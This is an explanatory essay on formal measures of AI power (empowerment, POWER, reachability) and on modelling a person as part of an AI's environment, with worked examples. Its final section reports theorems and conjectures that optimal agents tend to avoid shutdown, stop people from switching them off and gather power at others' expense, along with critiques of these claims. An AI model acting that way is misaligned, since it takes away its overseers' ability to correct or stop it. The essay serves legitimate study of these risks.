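# Treating people as part of the environment in single-agent measures of AI power

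## What do single-agent power measures count?

Single-agent power measures are formulas that assign a number to an agent's situation according to how much the agent could bring about from there. In AI safety, such a number would help to recognise an AI that is amassing power and to track how much power people keep as AI systems spread through institutions (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*). The best-known formulas come from models with one agent.

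An AI runs the doors, lift, heating and delivery trolley in an office building at night, while one person is still at work on the third floor. The AI can send the trolley to any corridor and lock any door. It can also stop the lift, in which case the person will take the stairs, or turn off the heating, in which case the person will probably go home. A measure of the AI's power would presumably include what the AI can do with the trolley. Whether it also includes the person's walk down the stairs, and under what description, depends on how the measure models the building.

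### One agent and its environment

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). Each state describes everything the model includes about the situation, such as which doors are locked, where the trolley is and whether the lift is running. In each state, the agent picks an action from a list, and the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Sending the trolley to the second floor might succeed with probability 0.95 and leave it stuck in the lift with probability 0.05. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so any part of the past that still has an effect must be included in the state. A policy is a rule for how the agent acts in each state.

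A reward function R represents the agent's goals by assigning a number to each state. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards, and the optimal value, V*(s), is the highest value any policy can achieve from state s.

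### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) because they wanted a utility function that would suit any organism without being redesigned for each task. They noticed that money, rank among chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player) are all worth having before one knows what to do with them. They treated the agent's actions as messages, the world as a possibly noisy channel, and the agent's later sensor reading as the receiver.

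The number itself comes from information theory. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, that learning one thing reduces one's uncertainty about another; the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds is worth one bit. Suppose the agent takes one of two actions with equal probability. If an observer can always tell from the later state which action it was, the mutual information between action and state is one bit. If the later state is the same either way, it is zero. The figure depends on how often the agent takes each action, and channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions would give. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions, A, to the state S_n that the agent can observe afterwards:

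Empowerment_n(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S_n | s)

Empowerment measures an agent's potential influence, because it takes the maximum over possible action distributions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the distribution that achieves this maximum differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent acts on. In a given state, an AI that leaves the trolley parked all night has the same empowerment as one that keeps it moving.

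Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. When the dynamics are deterministic, each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so no uncertainty remains and mutual information is just the uncertainty about the later state. This is greatest when the agent chooses its actions so that every state it can reach is equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so eight states give three bits.

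Noise lowers the capacity. If the AI can order the trolley left or right and the trolley goes the wrong way one time in ten, the capacity is about 0.53 bits instead of one. If it goes the wrong way half the time, the capacity is zero, although the trolley can still reach both places.

Empowerment counts only outcomes that the agent's sensor can distinguish, as an experiment by Klyubin and colleagues shows. Their agent moves on an unbounded grid, one cell at a time or not at all. It can reach 61 cells within five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it stands. When they added a box that the agent could both push and sense, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or roughly 220 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that would not move lowered empowerment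 nearby, to 5.86 bits at the lowest, because it blocked the agent's way. The same formula was used in every case. It counts any difference the agent's actions make to the part of the state the agent observes, and has no separate term for differences in the box's position.

Later versions change the details, but each still measures a capacity from one agent's behaviour to later states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let the agent react to what it observes along the way, and they measure the information in the whole trajectory. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, replace fixed action sequences with labelled policies, called "skills", and replace the state after n steps with the state at a random future time whose distribution depends on the discount factor. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses a similar definition as the reward for training a policy.

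### POWER

Empowerment has no goals in it. POWER, in capitals to set it apart from the everyday word, is built from them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper they published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, started from the idea in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP a reward function can stand for a goal and the optimal value for the agent's ability to achieve it. Averaging over many reward functions gives the measure:

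POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The expectation E averages over reward functions drawn from a distribution that the modeller chooses, such as one that gives each state an independent reward between 0 and 1. For each draw, V* is what the agent would obtain if it knew that reward function and acted optimally for it. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward just for being in its current state, whatever it does next. The remaining future rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, and the sum of these weights, γ/(1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to one. POWER is therefore an average reward per future step, and it lies between 0 and 1 when rewards do.

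The agent optimises for each goal after learning it, and the formula then averages the results over goals. This order matters because an agent that had to choose one policy beforehand would expect 1/2 from every state, since any fixed route through independent rewards earns the mean. In Turner and colleagues' worked example, a state the agent can never leave, such as being shut down, has POWER 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places, including the current one, has POWER 2/3, which is the expected value of the larger of two random draws.

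POWER depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If the only reward function considered gives reward for being shut down, then shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across all the ways of reassigning rewards to states. They prove that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first has more POWER in at least half of the reassignments where the two differ. The definition also assumes that the agent acts optimally. A person could follow a policy that includes buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win the lottery. Their appendix therefore offers a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about.

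### Reachability and how the three are related

Reachability concerns which states an agent can bring about, and with what probability. A definition can easily leave out the probability. For example, Turner and colleagues define REACH as the set of all states that have a positive chance of occurring after a given action, so a state with a one-in-a-million chance counts the same as a certain one.

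Empowerment and POWER both summarise what the agent can reach. A possible future can be described by listing how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state. The lists produced by all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents POWER and empowerment as two ways of reducing this solid to a number. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the optimal value is how far the solid extends in that direction. POWER averages over directions. Empowerment, in the discounted version that Ji and colleagues use, is the solid's radius, the distance from the best central point to the farthest future, measured by a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are.

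Empowerment and POWER can rank two states differently, and Ji and colleagues construct a pair of states for which they do. For illustration, suppose that from the first state the agent can move with certainty to either of two places, where it will then stay. This gives one bit of empowerment and, with independent rewards between 0 and 1, POWER of 0.67. From the second state it can aim for any of three such places, but it reaches the intended one with probability 0.85 and otherwise ends up in one of the other two. Empowerment is lower, at 0.83 bits, but POWER is higher, at 0.69, because the third option raises the average reward by more than the less reliable aim reduces it. Ji and colleagues prove that in finite MDPs higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the reward an agent can obtain when it learns the rewards later, provided the rewards favour no state in advance. This guarantee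 does not extend to ranking states, and they show that in continuous state spaces empowerment can grow without bound while the benefit shrinks towards zero.

The measures mostly agree on simple maps. One example is a three-by-three grid with one agent, five actions (up, down, left, right, stay), no noise, and independent rewards between 0 and 1.

| Starting cell | Reachable in 1 step | Empowerment, 1 step | Reachable in 2 steps | Empowerment, 2 steps | POWER, γ near 0 |
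|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 cells | 1.58 bits | 6 cells | 2.58 bits | 0.75 |
| Middle of a side | 4 cells | 2.00 bits | 7 cells | 2.81 bits | 0.80 |
| Centre | 5 cells | 2.32 bits | 9 cells | 3.17 bits | 0.83 |

The centre scores highest in every column, but its lead depends on the horizon. The agent can get from any cell to any other in four steps, so four-step empowerment is 3.17 bits everywhere. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 0.9 everywhere, because the few steps needed to reach the best cell matter very little compared with the unlimited time the agent can stay there. Salge and colleagues use the name "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for the general problem that the measure no longer distinguishes between states when an agent can reach everything from anywhere.

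"Central" here means central in the map of states, which may differ from the floor plan. In another grid that Ji and colleagues tested, a key gives access to further areas. The agent that seeks high empowerment fetches the key before walking to the middle, because its empowerment is highest when it is in the middle with the key.

### Models with more than one agent

A Markov game is the same kind of model with several agents, whose actions together determine the next state. In the version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set out, a person and a robot act at the same moment, and the probability of each next state depends on both actions. How well a policy serves one agent therefore depends on what the other does. A best response is the policy that serves an agent best, given the other agents' policies, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest.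 If the person and the robot meet in a corridor and both want to get past, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are Nash equilibria. A modeller can still compute an agent's single-agent score inside such a game by fixing the other agent's policy and averaging over its actions.

Political theorists distinguish "power to", the ability to bring about outcomes, from "power over", the ability to affect what another person does or what happens to them. They disagree about which is basic. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes one camp that reduces all social power to power over others and another that takes power to effect outcomes as the core notion, while Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that the two are aspects of a single concept. Empowerment and POWER, as defined, measure "power to". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*,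 makes the related point that the theorems about POWER do not imply human disempowerment without a further premise about the agent's goals. An agent that seeks POWER is improving its position to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and those might be to benefit humanity or to save the whales.

Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formulation of empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. Empowerment relates one agent's actions to what that agent later observes, POWER averages over the rewards that one agent might have, and reachability concerns the states that one agent's policies lead to. None of these definitions includes a second agent, so a person can enter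 the calculation only in the way that an object such as a lift does, through the state and the transition function.

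## How is a person written into the transition function?

A modeller who wants a single-agent score for an AI that shares a building with a person can start from a Markov game containing both of them and take the person's choices out of it. The game's transition function, or kernel, is P(s′ | s, a_AI, a_H), where s′ is the next state and a_AI and a_H are the two actions. Here s is a joint state, which records the situation of the AI, the person and the objects together. The modeller fixes the person's policy, π_H(a_H | s), which gives the probability of each of the person's actions in each state, and averages over those actions:

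P′(s′ | s, a_AI) = Σ over a_H of π_H(a_H | s) × P(s′ | s, a_AI, a_H)

The only action P′ depends on is the AI's, so P′ is the transition function of an ordinary MDP. The definitions of empowerment, POWER and reachability therefore apply to it unchanged. Folding the person in means constructing P′, and a folded measure is a single-agent power measure computed from P′.

The formula is standard in multi-agent learning. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) calls the result an agent's "averaged" MDP and averages the agent's reward in the same way, since the reward may also depend on what the others do. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula for several other agents, which sums over every combination of their actions and weights each combination by the product of their policies. The transition function can therefore include any number of people, provided they choose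 independently of each other given the state.

### A worked step

Suppose the person on the third floor is about to leave when the AI decides whether to run or stop the lift. In this state the person takes the lift with probability 0.7, takes the stairs with probability 0.2 and stays with probability 0.1.

| Person's action | Probability | Where the person ends up if the AI runs the lift | Where the person ends up if the AI stops the lift |
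|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | 0.7 | Ground floor | Third floor |
| Take the stairs | 0.2 | Ground floor | Ground floor |
| Stay | 0.1 | Third floor | Third floor |
| After folding | – | Ground floor with probability 0.9 | Ground floor with probability 0.2 |

The person and the AI act at the same moment, so the person can react to the stopped lift only in the next step. The new state records that the lift is out of service, and the person's policy can have different probabilities there. If these are 0.9 for the stairs and 0.1 for staying, and the AI leaves the lift off, the person reaches the ground floor within two steps with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. In other models, the two take turns. The transition function in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers the change due to the assistant's action and then the change due to the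 person's next action, so the person reacts within a single step.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average the same table in the other direction. To score the human, they fix the robot's policy and average over the robot's actions, keeping the human's as a variable. If the AI stops the lift half the time, the person's transition function describes a lift that works half the time. Choosing the lift gets the person to the ground floor with probability 0.5, choosing the stairs with probability 1 and staying with probability 0.

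### What the average keeps and what it deletes

Folding keeps the effect of each AI action on the person's situation. For every joint state and AI action, P′ gives the probability that the person will next be on the ground floor, locked in a corridor or on the way home. It also gives probabilities for anything else the state records about the person. Applying P′ repeatedly gives these probabilities for longer plans.

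Folding the person's policy into the kernel removes their action set, because a_H no longer appears. In the game, we can ask what would happen if the person took the stairs (they would reach the ground floor whatever the AI does), but we can't express that question in the folded model. The policy disappears too, since only its product with the kernel remains. The person's goals disappear with the policy, because they were never in the kernel and could affect the outcome only through the policy.

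Many different games therefore give the same P′. In the lift example, it takes eight numbers to specify the game in this one state. Six are the probabilities of reaching the ground floor, one for each pair of actions, and two specify the policy, since its third probability follows from them. The folded model has only two numbers, 0.9 and 0.2. The same two numbers would describe a second building where the person always tries to leave, but the lift breaks down one time in ten and the stairwell door jams four times in five. They would also describe a third building with no person, only a parcel on a conveyor that reaches the ground floor with the same frequencies. If the match holds in the other states as well, any folded measure gives the AI the same score in all three buildings, even though a person who remains upstairs with the lift switched on has chosen to stay in the first building and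 is stuck there by a breakdown in the second.

Information disappears at two points. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues name both, although they are writing about an observer who tries to infer a person's goal from a trajectory. In "goal-policy aliasing", different goals lead to the same behaviour, as when one person takes the lift to catch a train and another takes it to get away from the noise. In "policy-trajectory ambiguity", different behaviours lead to outcomes that look the same.

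Randomness can also be moved from the world into the person. Fern and colleagues show that any partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose agent sees only part of the state, can be rewritten as a problem of assisting someone in a world where actions have deterministic outcomes. All the randomness is then in that person's policy. The game specifies whether a given probability belongs to the person or to the building, but P′ does not.

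### Where the fixed policy comes from

The formula needs a π_H, and a modeller can assume one. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, have their robot assume that a human sometimes acts from habit and otherwise makes a Boltzmann choice, which means picking better actions more often but not always. The modelled human expects the robot to take the worst action that its commitments allow. They state that they chose this expectation to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not for realism. An assumed policy can therefore be a design decision about the AI, and a score based on one should not be read as a prediction about people.

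A second source for the model of the person is data. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways for a robot to learn how a human acts. It can treat the human as a black box and learn the policy directly, or it can model the human as an agent using a theory of mind. Fern and colleagues combine observation with the assumption that people are approximately rational. Their assistant initially gives more probability to policies that are closer to optimal, then updates on what the person does, which lets it learn a usable model from little experience.

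The modeller can also compute the policy that would be optimal for a person with no AI present, then keep it fixed when the AI is added, as some experiments on POWER do. How closely such a policy resembles a real person is an empirical question. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared several models of people building houses in the video game Minecraft. They trained two models by reinforcement learning to build efficiently alone, and others to imitate 18 recorded sessions with five human subjects. They scored each model on cross entropy, which measures how badly it predicts what people do next, so lower is better.

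| Stand-in for the person | Cross entropy, people building alone | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Human subjects | – | 25% | 95% |

The stand-in trained by reinforcement learning predicts people poorly and, in the first three minutes, builds about three times as fast as they do. Pure imitation predicts individual actions best but falls behind over time, apparently because small errors accumulate. Only the combination of the two methods comes close on both counts. Any of these policies would give a well-defined P′ and a precise folded score, but that precision would not be evidence that the policy was right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly caution that their results hold for the modelled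 human and apply to the actual one only as far as the model is accurate.

Some modellers fold a person into the transition function without writing down a human policy. In *AvE* (2020), which trains an assistant to increase a human's empowerment, the assistant does not know the human's policy, so the transition function over the joint state includes the changes the human causes. An assistant that learns by trial and error doesn't need an explicit human policy, because each time it acts while the person is present, the next state it observes is a sample from the resulting transition function, P′.

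### When folding is exact

Averaging over the person's actions is exact if the person follows a fixed policy that depends only on the present state. The game's probability of moving from s to s′ is a double sum over the AI's actions and the person's actions. Summing over the person's actions first gives P′ and leaves the single-agent formula. So whatever policy the AI follows, every sequence of joint states has the same probability in the folded MDP as in the game. This requires the AI and the person to choose independently given the state. If the AI's sensor registers the person's action directly, the modeller also has to record that action in the next state.

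*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes exact reductions, which a theorem guarantees, from structural analogies, which share a form but can fail. The common claim that an agent among other agents faces a Markov decision process (MDP) is exact while the others keep their policies fixed, but it is false during a training run in which all the agents are learning at once.

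"Fixed" does not have to mean forgetful. Suppose the loading bay opens only from a panel on the third floor, and the AI can ask the person over the intercom to open it. The bay closes again after each delivery. The person agrees to the first two requests and refuses every later one. If the state records only that the bay is closed and the person is at the panel, no single probability describes what happens when the AI asks, because the answer is 1 on two occasions and 0 after that. Adding a count of the requests granted so far to the state solves the problem:

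| Requests granted so far | Probability that the bay opens when the AI asks | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the count included in the state, the person's policy no longer depends on history and can be folded exactly into the transition function. A modeller who left the count out might see the person grant two of four requests in a night and set the probability of each grant at 0.5. That model gives the AI a 5 in 16 chance of getting the bay open at least three times, which is impossible, and only a 0.5 chance that the first request succeeds, which is certain.

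The method is general. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that a player whose opponents remember only a bounded stretch of past play faces an MDP with finitely many states, one for each possible content of that memory. The player has a best response that depends only on the memory state, so a strategy with unlimited memory cannot do better. If the person's memory has no such bound, the modeller can use the entire history as the state, as long as the model covers a finite number of steps. The number of states can then become very large, since a building with three joint states has 3^10 = 59,049 possible ten-step continuations.

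A person who learns by a fixed rule is another case of history dependence. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning which of several options gives the most reward. In simulations, under most learning rules, the robot helped when it had the correct model of how the person learns. When it instead assumed that the person already chose almost optimally, its help was sometimes worse than none. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise found that an imitation model given the history predicted their builders better than one given only the present state. They suggest that such a model could also pick up differences in skill between people.

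Uncertainty about which policy a person follows calls for the same treatment. Suppose half of all night workers grant every request and half grant none. A randomly chosen worker grants three requests in a row with probability 0.5, but a transition function that applies a fresh 0.5 chance to each request makes that probability 0.125. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), a paper on solving games by repeatedly computing best responses, notes that choosing an opponent's policy at random formally creates a POMDP, because the player cannot see which policy was drawn. If the state includes the relevant history, a single policy can replace the mixture. For the night workers, this policy grants the first request with probability 0.5 and then repeats its first response.

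In all these cases, the person responds to what the AI has done. If the person instead responds to the AI's policy itself, including what it would do in situations that have not come up, there is no single π_H to average over, and P′ differs for each AI policy.

### Why modellers fold

One reason is that an MDP has a single optimal value for each state, which repeated improvement reaches from any starting guess. POWER needs this value, V*(s), for every reward function it averages over, and a game may not have a single such value. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two players want to go out together but disagree about whether to see opera or football. The game has three Nash equilibria, worth 2, 1 and 2/3 to the player who prefers opera, so its value to that player is undefined until someone selects an equilibrium. If the other player's choice is fixed, the value is 2 for opera and 1 for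 football. Folding produces one number each time, but the modeller has still made a selection by assuming what the other player does.

Heitzig and Potham design their robot to work out the humans' behaviour before it decides on its own policy, partly because this order avoids multiple equilibria and the difficulty of learning while the other side is also changing.

Computation is the other main reason. Garrido-Merchán notes that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. A solution always exists, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard when a human and an AI share a goal but each see only part of the world. No algorithm can solve that problem in time polynomial in its size. There may also be several best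 pairs, because the two can settle on different conventions for coordinating or communicating. By contrast, an ordinary MDP can be solved in time polynomial in its numbers of states and actions, although adding histories to the state makes those numbers grow quickly.

Research on AI assistants relies heavily on this simplification. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows its parameters θ, such as which house they are trying to build. When the person's policy is known and fixed, folding gives the assistant the transition function

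P′(s′ | s, θ, a_AI) = Σ over a_H of π_H(a_H | s, θ) × P(s′ | s, a_AI, a_H)

Fern and colleagues show that if the assistant also knew θ, it would face an MDP. Since it does not, θ becomes a fixed part of the state that the assistant cannot see, and the problem is a POMDP. The person's actions remain in the model as observations because they give the assistant evidence about θ. For example, someone who lays out a rectangle of stone is probably not building a tower. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with the general result that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is a single-agent POMDP.

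The equivalence removes the second decision-maker, but the problem is still hard. Fern and colleagues prove that planning over a limited number of steps with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a certain outcome, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Laidlaw and colleagues' task had more than 10^400 possible houses, and a standard reinforcement-learning method produced an assistant that hardly helped. They then trained a network to predict the goal and the person's next action, and planned with those predictions. With the combined imitation-and-planning model as the fixed human, their assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the modelled human's actions from 245 to 179. Real people also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. A policy fixed in advance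 was therefore close enough to real behaviour for this task.

An assistance game still represents the person's goal when the person is treated as part of the environment, because the modeller has written the goal into the state and made the AI's reward depend on it. Empowerment and POWER, as usually defined, have no term for another agent's goal.

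## Does the AI's score include its ability to move people?

The AI's score includes its ability to move people as long as the state records what happens to them. When a modeller treats a person as part of the environment, her location is part of the joint state, and both empowerment and POWER count whatever the AI's actions can change in that state. A model small enough to solve by hand shows how much she adds to the AI's score.

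### A lamp and a person

An AI controls a lamp and an intercom. At each step it turns the lamp on or off and asks a person to go to room A or room B. She goes to the room it asks for with probability q and to the other room with probability 1 − q, wherever she is. There are four joint states, (on, A), (on, B), (off, A) and (off, B), and the AI has four actions. If q is 0.9 and the AI turns the lamp on and asks for room A, the next state is (on, A) with probability 0.9 and (on, B) with probability 0.1.

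To find the empowerment, suppose the AI takes each action a quarter of the time, which gives the highest mutual information in this model. The four joint states are then equally likely, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. An observer who learns the action knows the lamp's setting for certain but may still be unsure about the room. That remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy, H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q). It is 0 when q is 1, about 0.47 when q is 0.9, and 1 when q is 0.5. Subtracting it from 2 bits gives

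Empowerment = 1 + (1 − H(q)) bits

The lamp contributes 1 bit and the person contributes the rest. The total is 2 bits if she always goes where the AI asks, about 1.53 bits if she does so nine times in ten, and 1 bit if her movements are unrelated to the requests. It is also 2 bits at q = 0, where she always does the opposite, which is relevant to resistance. If she never leaves room A, the AI controls only the lamp, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

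POWER requires a distribution over rewards. Here, each of the four joint states has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As the discount factor approaches zero, only the next state matters, and POWER approaches the expected reward of the AI's best action, averaged over the possible reward functions. If the person always obeys, the AI can bring about whichever joint state has the highest reward, so POWER approaches 4/5, the expected maximum of four draws. If she never leaves room A, the AI can choose only between (on, A) and (off, A), so POWER approaches 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws.

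If she moves at random, the AI still chooses the lamp setting, but each setting now yields the average of its rewards in the two rooms. These averages tend to lie closer to 1/2 than single draws do, so the AI gains less by picking the larger one. Its expected reward is 37/60, or about 0.62. For values of q between 1/2 and 1, the AI asks for the better room, and its expected reward is q times that room's reward plus (1 − q) times the other room's. POWER is then (7 + 4q + q²)/15.

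| What the person does | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes where the AI asks | 2.00 bits | 0.80 |
| Goes where the AI asks 9 times in 10 | 1.53 bits | 0.76 |
| Goes where the AI asks 6 times in 10 | 1.03 bits | 0.65 |
| Moves at random | 1.00 bit | 0.62 |
| Never leaves room A | 1.00 bit | 0.67 |

In this model the figures do not depend on the horizon or the discount factor, because the AI faces the same choice at every step.

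The AI's empowerment is the same with a person who moves at random as with one who never moves, since the AI influences neither. Its POWER is lower with the person who moves at random, because chance decides part of an outcome that the AI may care about. Someone who complies six times in ten gives the AI slightly more empowerment than someone who never moves, but slightly less POWER. POWER is higher with the person who never moves whenever q, the probability of complying, is between 0.5 and about 0.65.

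A better formula would not remove every disagreement about which situation has more power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares two situations that can be illustrated with the four joint states here. In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with any of three outcomes does better in the first situation, where it is certain to get one of them, than in the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent is more likely to prefer under every impartial way of drawing its goals. Empowerment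 and POWER both rank all situations, so both must sometimes fail as predictions.

When the person is obedient, though, both measures count her room exactly as much as the lamp. The room and the lamp each contribute one bit of empowerment, and swapping the labels "lamp" and "room" throughout the model would leave both scores unchanged. At q = 0.9 she contributes 0.53 bits, the same as a delivery trolley that goes the wrong way one time in ten.

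The score therefore includes the AI's ability to move her, but only as part of a total. To find how much that ability contributes, a modeller has to recalculate the score without the AI's influence over her and take the difference. In this model, the answer is clear for empowerment, but for POWER it depends on what replaces her obedience. The obedient person adds 0.13 compared with someone who never moves, and 0.18 compared with someone who moves at random.

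### What the state and the sensors record

Suppose the modeller leaves the person's room out of the state, so that only the lamp remains. The AI's empowerment is then 1 bit and its POWER 2/3 for every value of q. The person still goes where the AI asks as often as before, but the scores no longer reflect this.

The same thing happens with empowerment if the state includes her room but the AI's sensor does not register it. In Klyubin and colleagues' experiment, the agent likewise gained no empowerment from a box it could push but not sense. An AI that can send people out of a building over a loudspeaker, but has no camera or door sensor, gets no credit for that ability. Someone assessing the danger to those people would do better to calculate empowerment from the full joint state than from what the AI can observe. Salge and colleagues also distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its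 own estimate, which may be wrong if its model of the world is poor. An AI with a poor model could therefore underestimate its influence on people.

POWER also depends on how much detail the state records. Suppose the person always goes to the room the AI asks for, then picks one of its four chairs at random. If the state records the chair, there are sixteen joint states instead of four. Empowerment remains 2 bits, because the AI has no influence over the chair. POWER, with an independent reward for each of the sixteen states, falls from 0.80 to about 0.65, because each action's expected reward is now the average of four rewards. The AI's control over the lamp and the room hasn't changed. If she also took whichever chair the AI named, empowerment would be 4 bits and POWER would be 16/17, or about 0.94.

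Her room and the lamp count equally only because the model gives each two possible values. A lamp with four brightness settings would contribute 2 bits, twice as much as an obedient person who can be in either of two rooms. Neither formula accounts for the fact that her location may matter more than the lamp's brightness.

The modeller can also change how much her behaviour affects POWER by choosing different reward functions. If rewards depend only on the lamp, POWER is 2/3 whatever she does. If they depend only on which room she is in, POWER is (1 + q)/3, which ranges from 1/2 when she moves at random to 2/3 when she always obeys.

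This problem also came up when Daniel Filan interviewed Alex Turner, one of the researchers who introduced POWER, on the podcast AXRP. They were discussing attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an AI for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals, which were random in the first experiments. Filan pointed out that these goals could describe a gas by its temperature and pressure or by the position of every molecule, and that people would care only about side effects on temperature and pressure. Turner suggested writing the additional goals in the same format as the AI's main goal, which will usually divide the world into objects. This rule is sensible for avoiding side effects such as broken vases, but it is less helpful for measuring power over people, because if an AI's task concerns only lamps, the format of its main goal could leave people out.

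### When people do things for the AI

People can also raise the AI's score when the state leaves them out. Suppose the state records only two lamps. The AI can switch the first lamp itself, but the second has only a manual switch, which a person will set as the AI asks. The AI's empowerment is 2 bits while she is willing to help and 1 bit if she stops. Her compliance adds one bit, as it did when the state recorded her room, but the bit now comes from what she does to the lamp.

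Turner gave an example on AXRP in which someone planning a shopping trip can phone a friend who has a car and either ask for a lift or end the friendship. After asking for the lift, they could do everything they could have done after ending the friendship, and they could also go places in the friend's car. By Turner and colleagues' theorem about copied options, keeping the friend therefore tends to give more POWER and tends to be optimal. Turner acknowledged that the theorem has a strict condition, which is that the options must be copied exactly.

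People can lower the score in the same indirect way. Someone standing in a narrow corridor would block a delivery robot, as the immovable box blocked the agent in the grid experiment. Klyubin and colleagues also suggest modeling a predator by assuming that once it has eaten the agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect, which makes the agent's empowerment zero. A person with access to the AI's off switch could be modeled the same way, as a chance that all the AI's later actions will have the same effect.

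### From a high score to harm

A high score would be a clear warning sign if AIs could reach it only at people's expense. Turner and colleagues suspect that AIs would often reach it that way. Some of their theorems concern agents that maximise long-run average reward. Such an agent eventually settles into one state or a repeating cycle of states, and shutdown is only one of these options. Under most ways of reassigning the rewards, another option is better than shutdown, so avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues infer that these agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They then conjecture that optimal agents with a discount factor near 1 will usually gather resources to gain power, and that this will leave other agents worse off.

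The theorems cover shutdown in finite MDPs, but the conjecture extrapolates from them. Turner and colleagues also mention a two-player game in which an agent that minimised the human's empowerment became an adversary. That result concerns a low score for the human and does not show that a high score for the agent has the same effect.

On AXRP, Filan pointed out that someone can gain power without reducing anyone else's. For example, someone who invents the computer and sells copies also gives the buyers new abilities. Turner said he did not yet understand such cases formally, but he gave an informal reason to expect conflict. Power is useful for most goals, so people already compete for it, and probably few easy ways to gain it remain. An AI seeking more power would therefore mostly have to take it from someone. His argument depends on how much unclaimed power there is, which neither empowerment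 nor POWER measures.

Thorstad argues that the theorems give the conjecture little support. One objection is that avoiding shutdown explains why an AI already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but supporting the conjecture requires a reason why the AI would try in the first place. It is also not enough that most goals favour keeping options open, because agents can value their options, as people do, without being willing to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

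Thorstad also constructs a case in which the theorems favor harmless behavior. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state stands for something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorems imply that entering it tends to be optimal. If we accept this conclusion, offering AIs a Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, but that means giving up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

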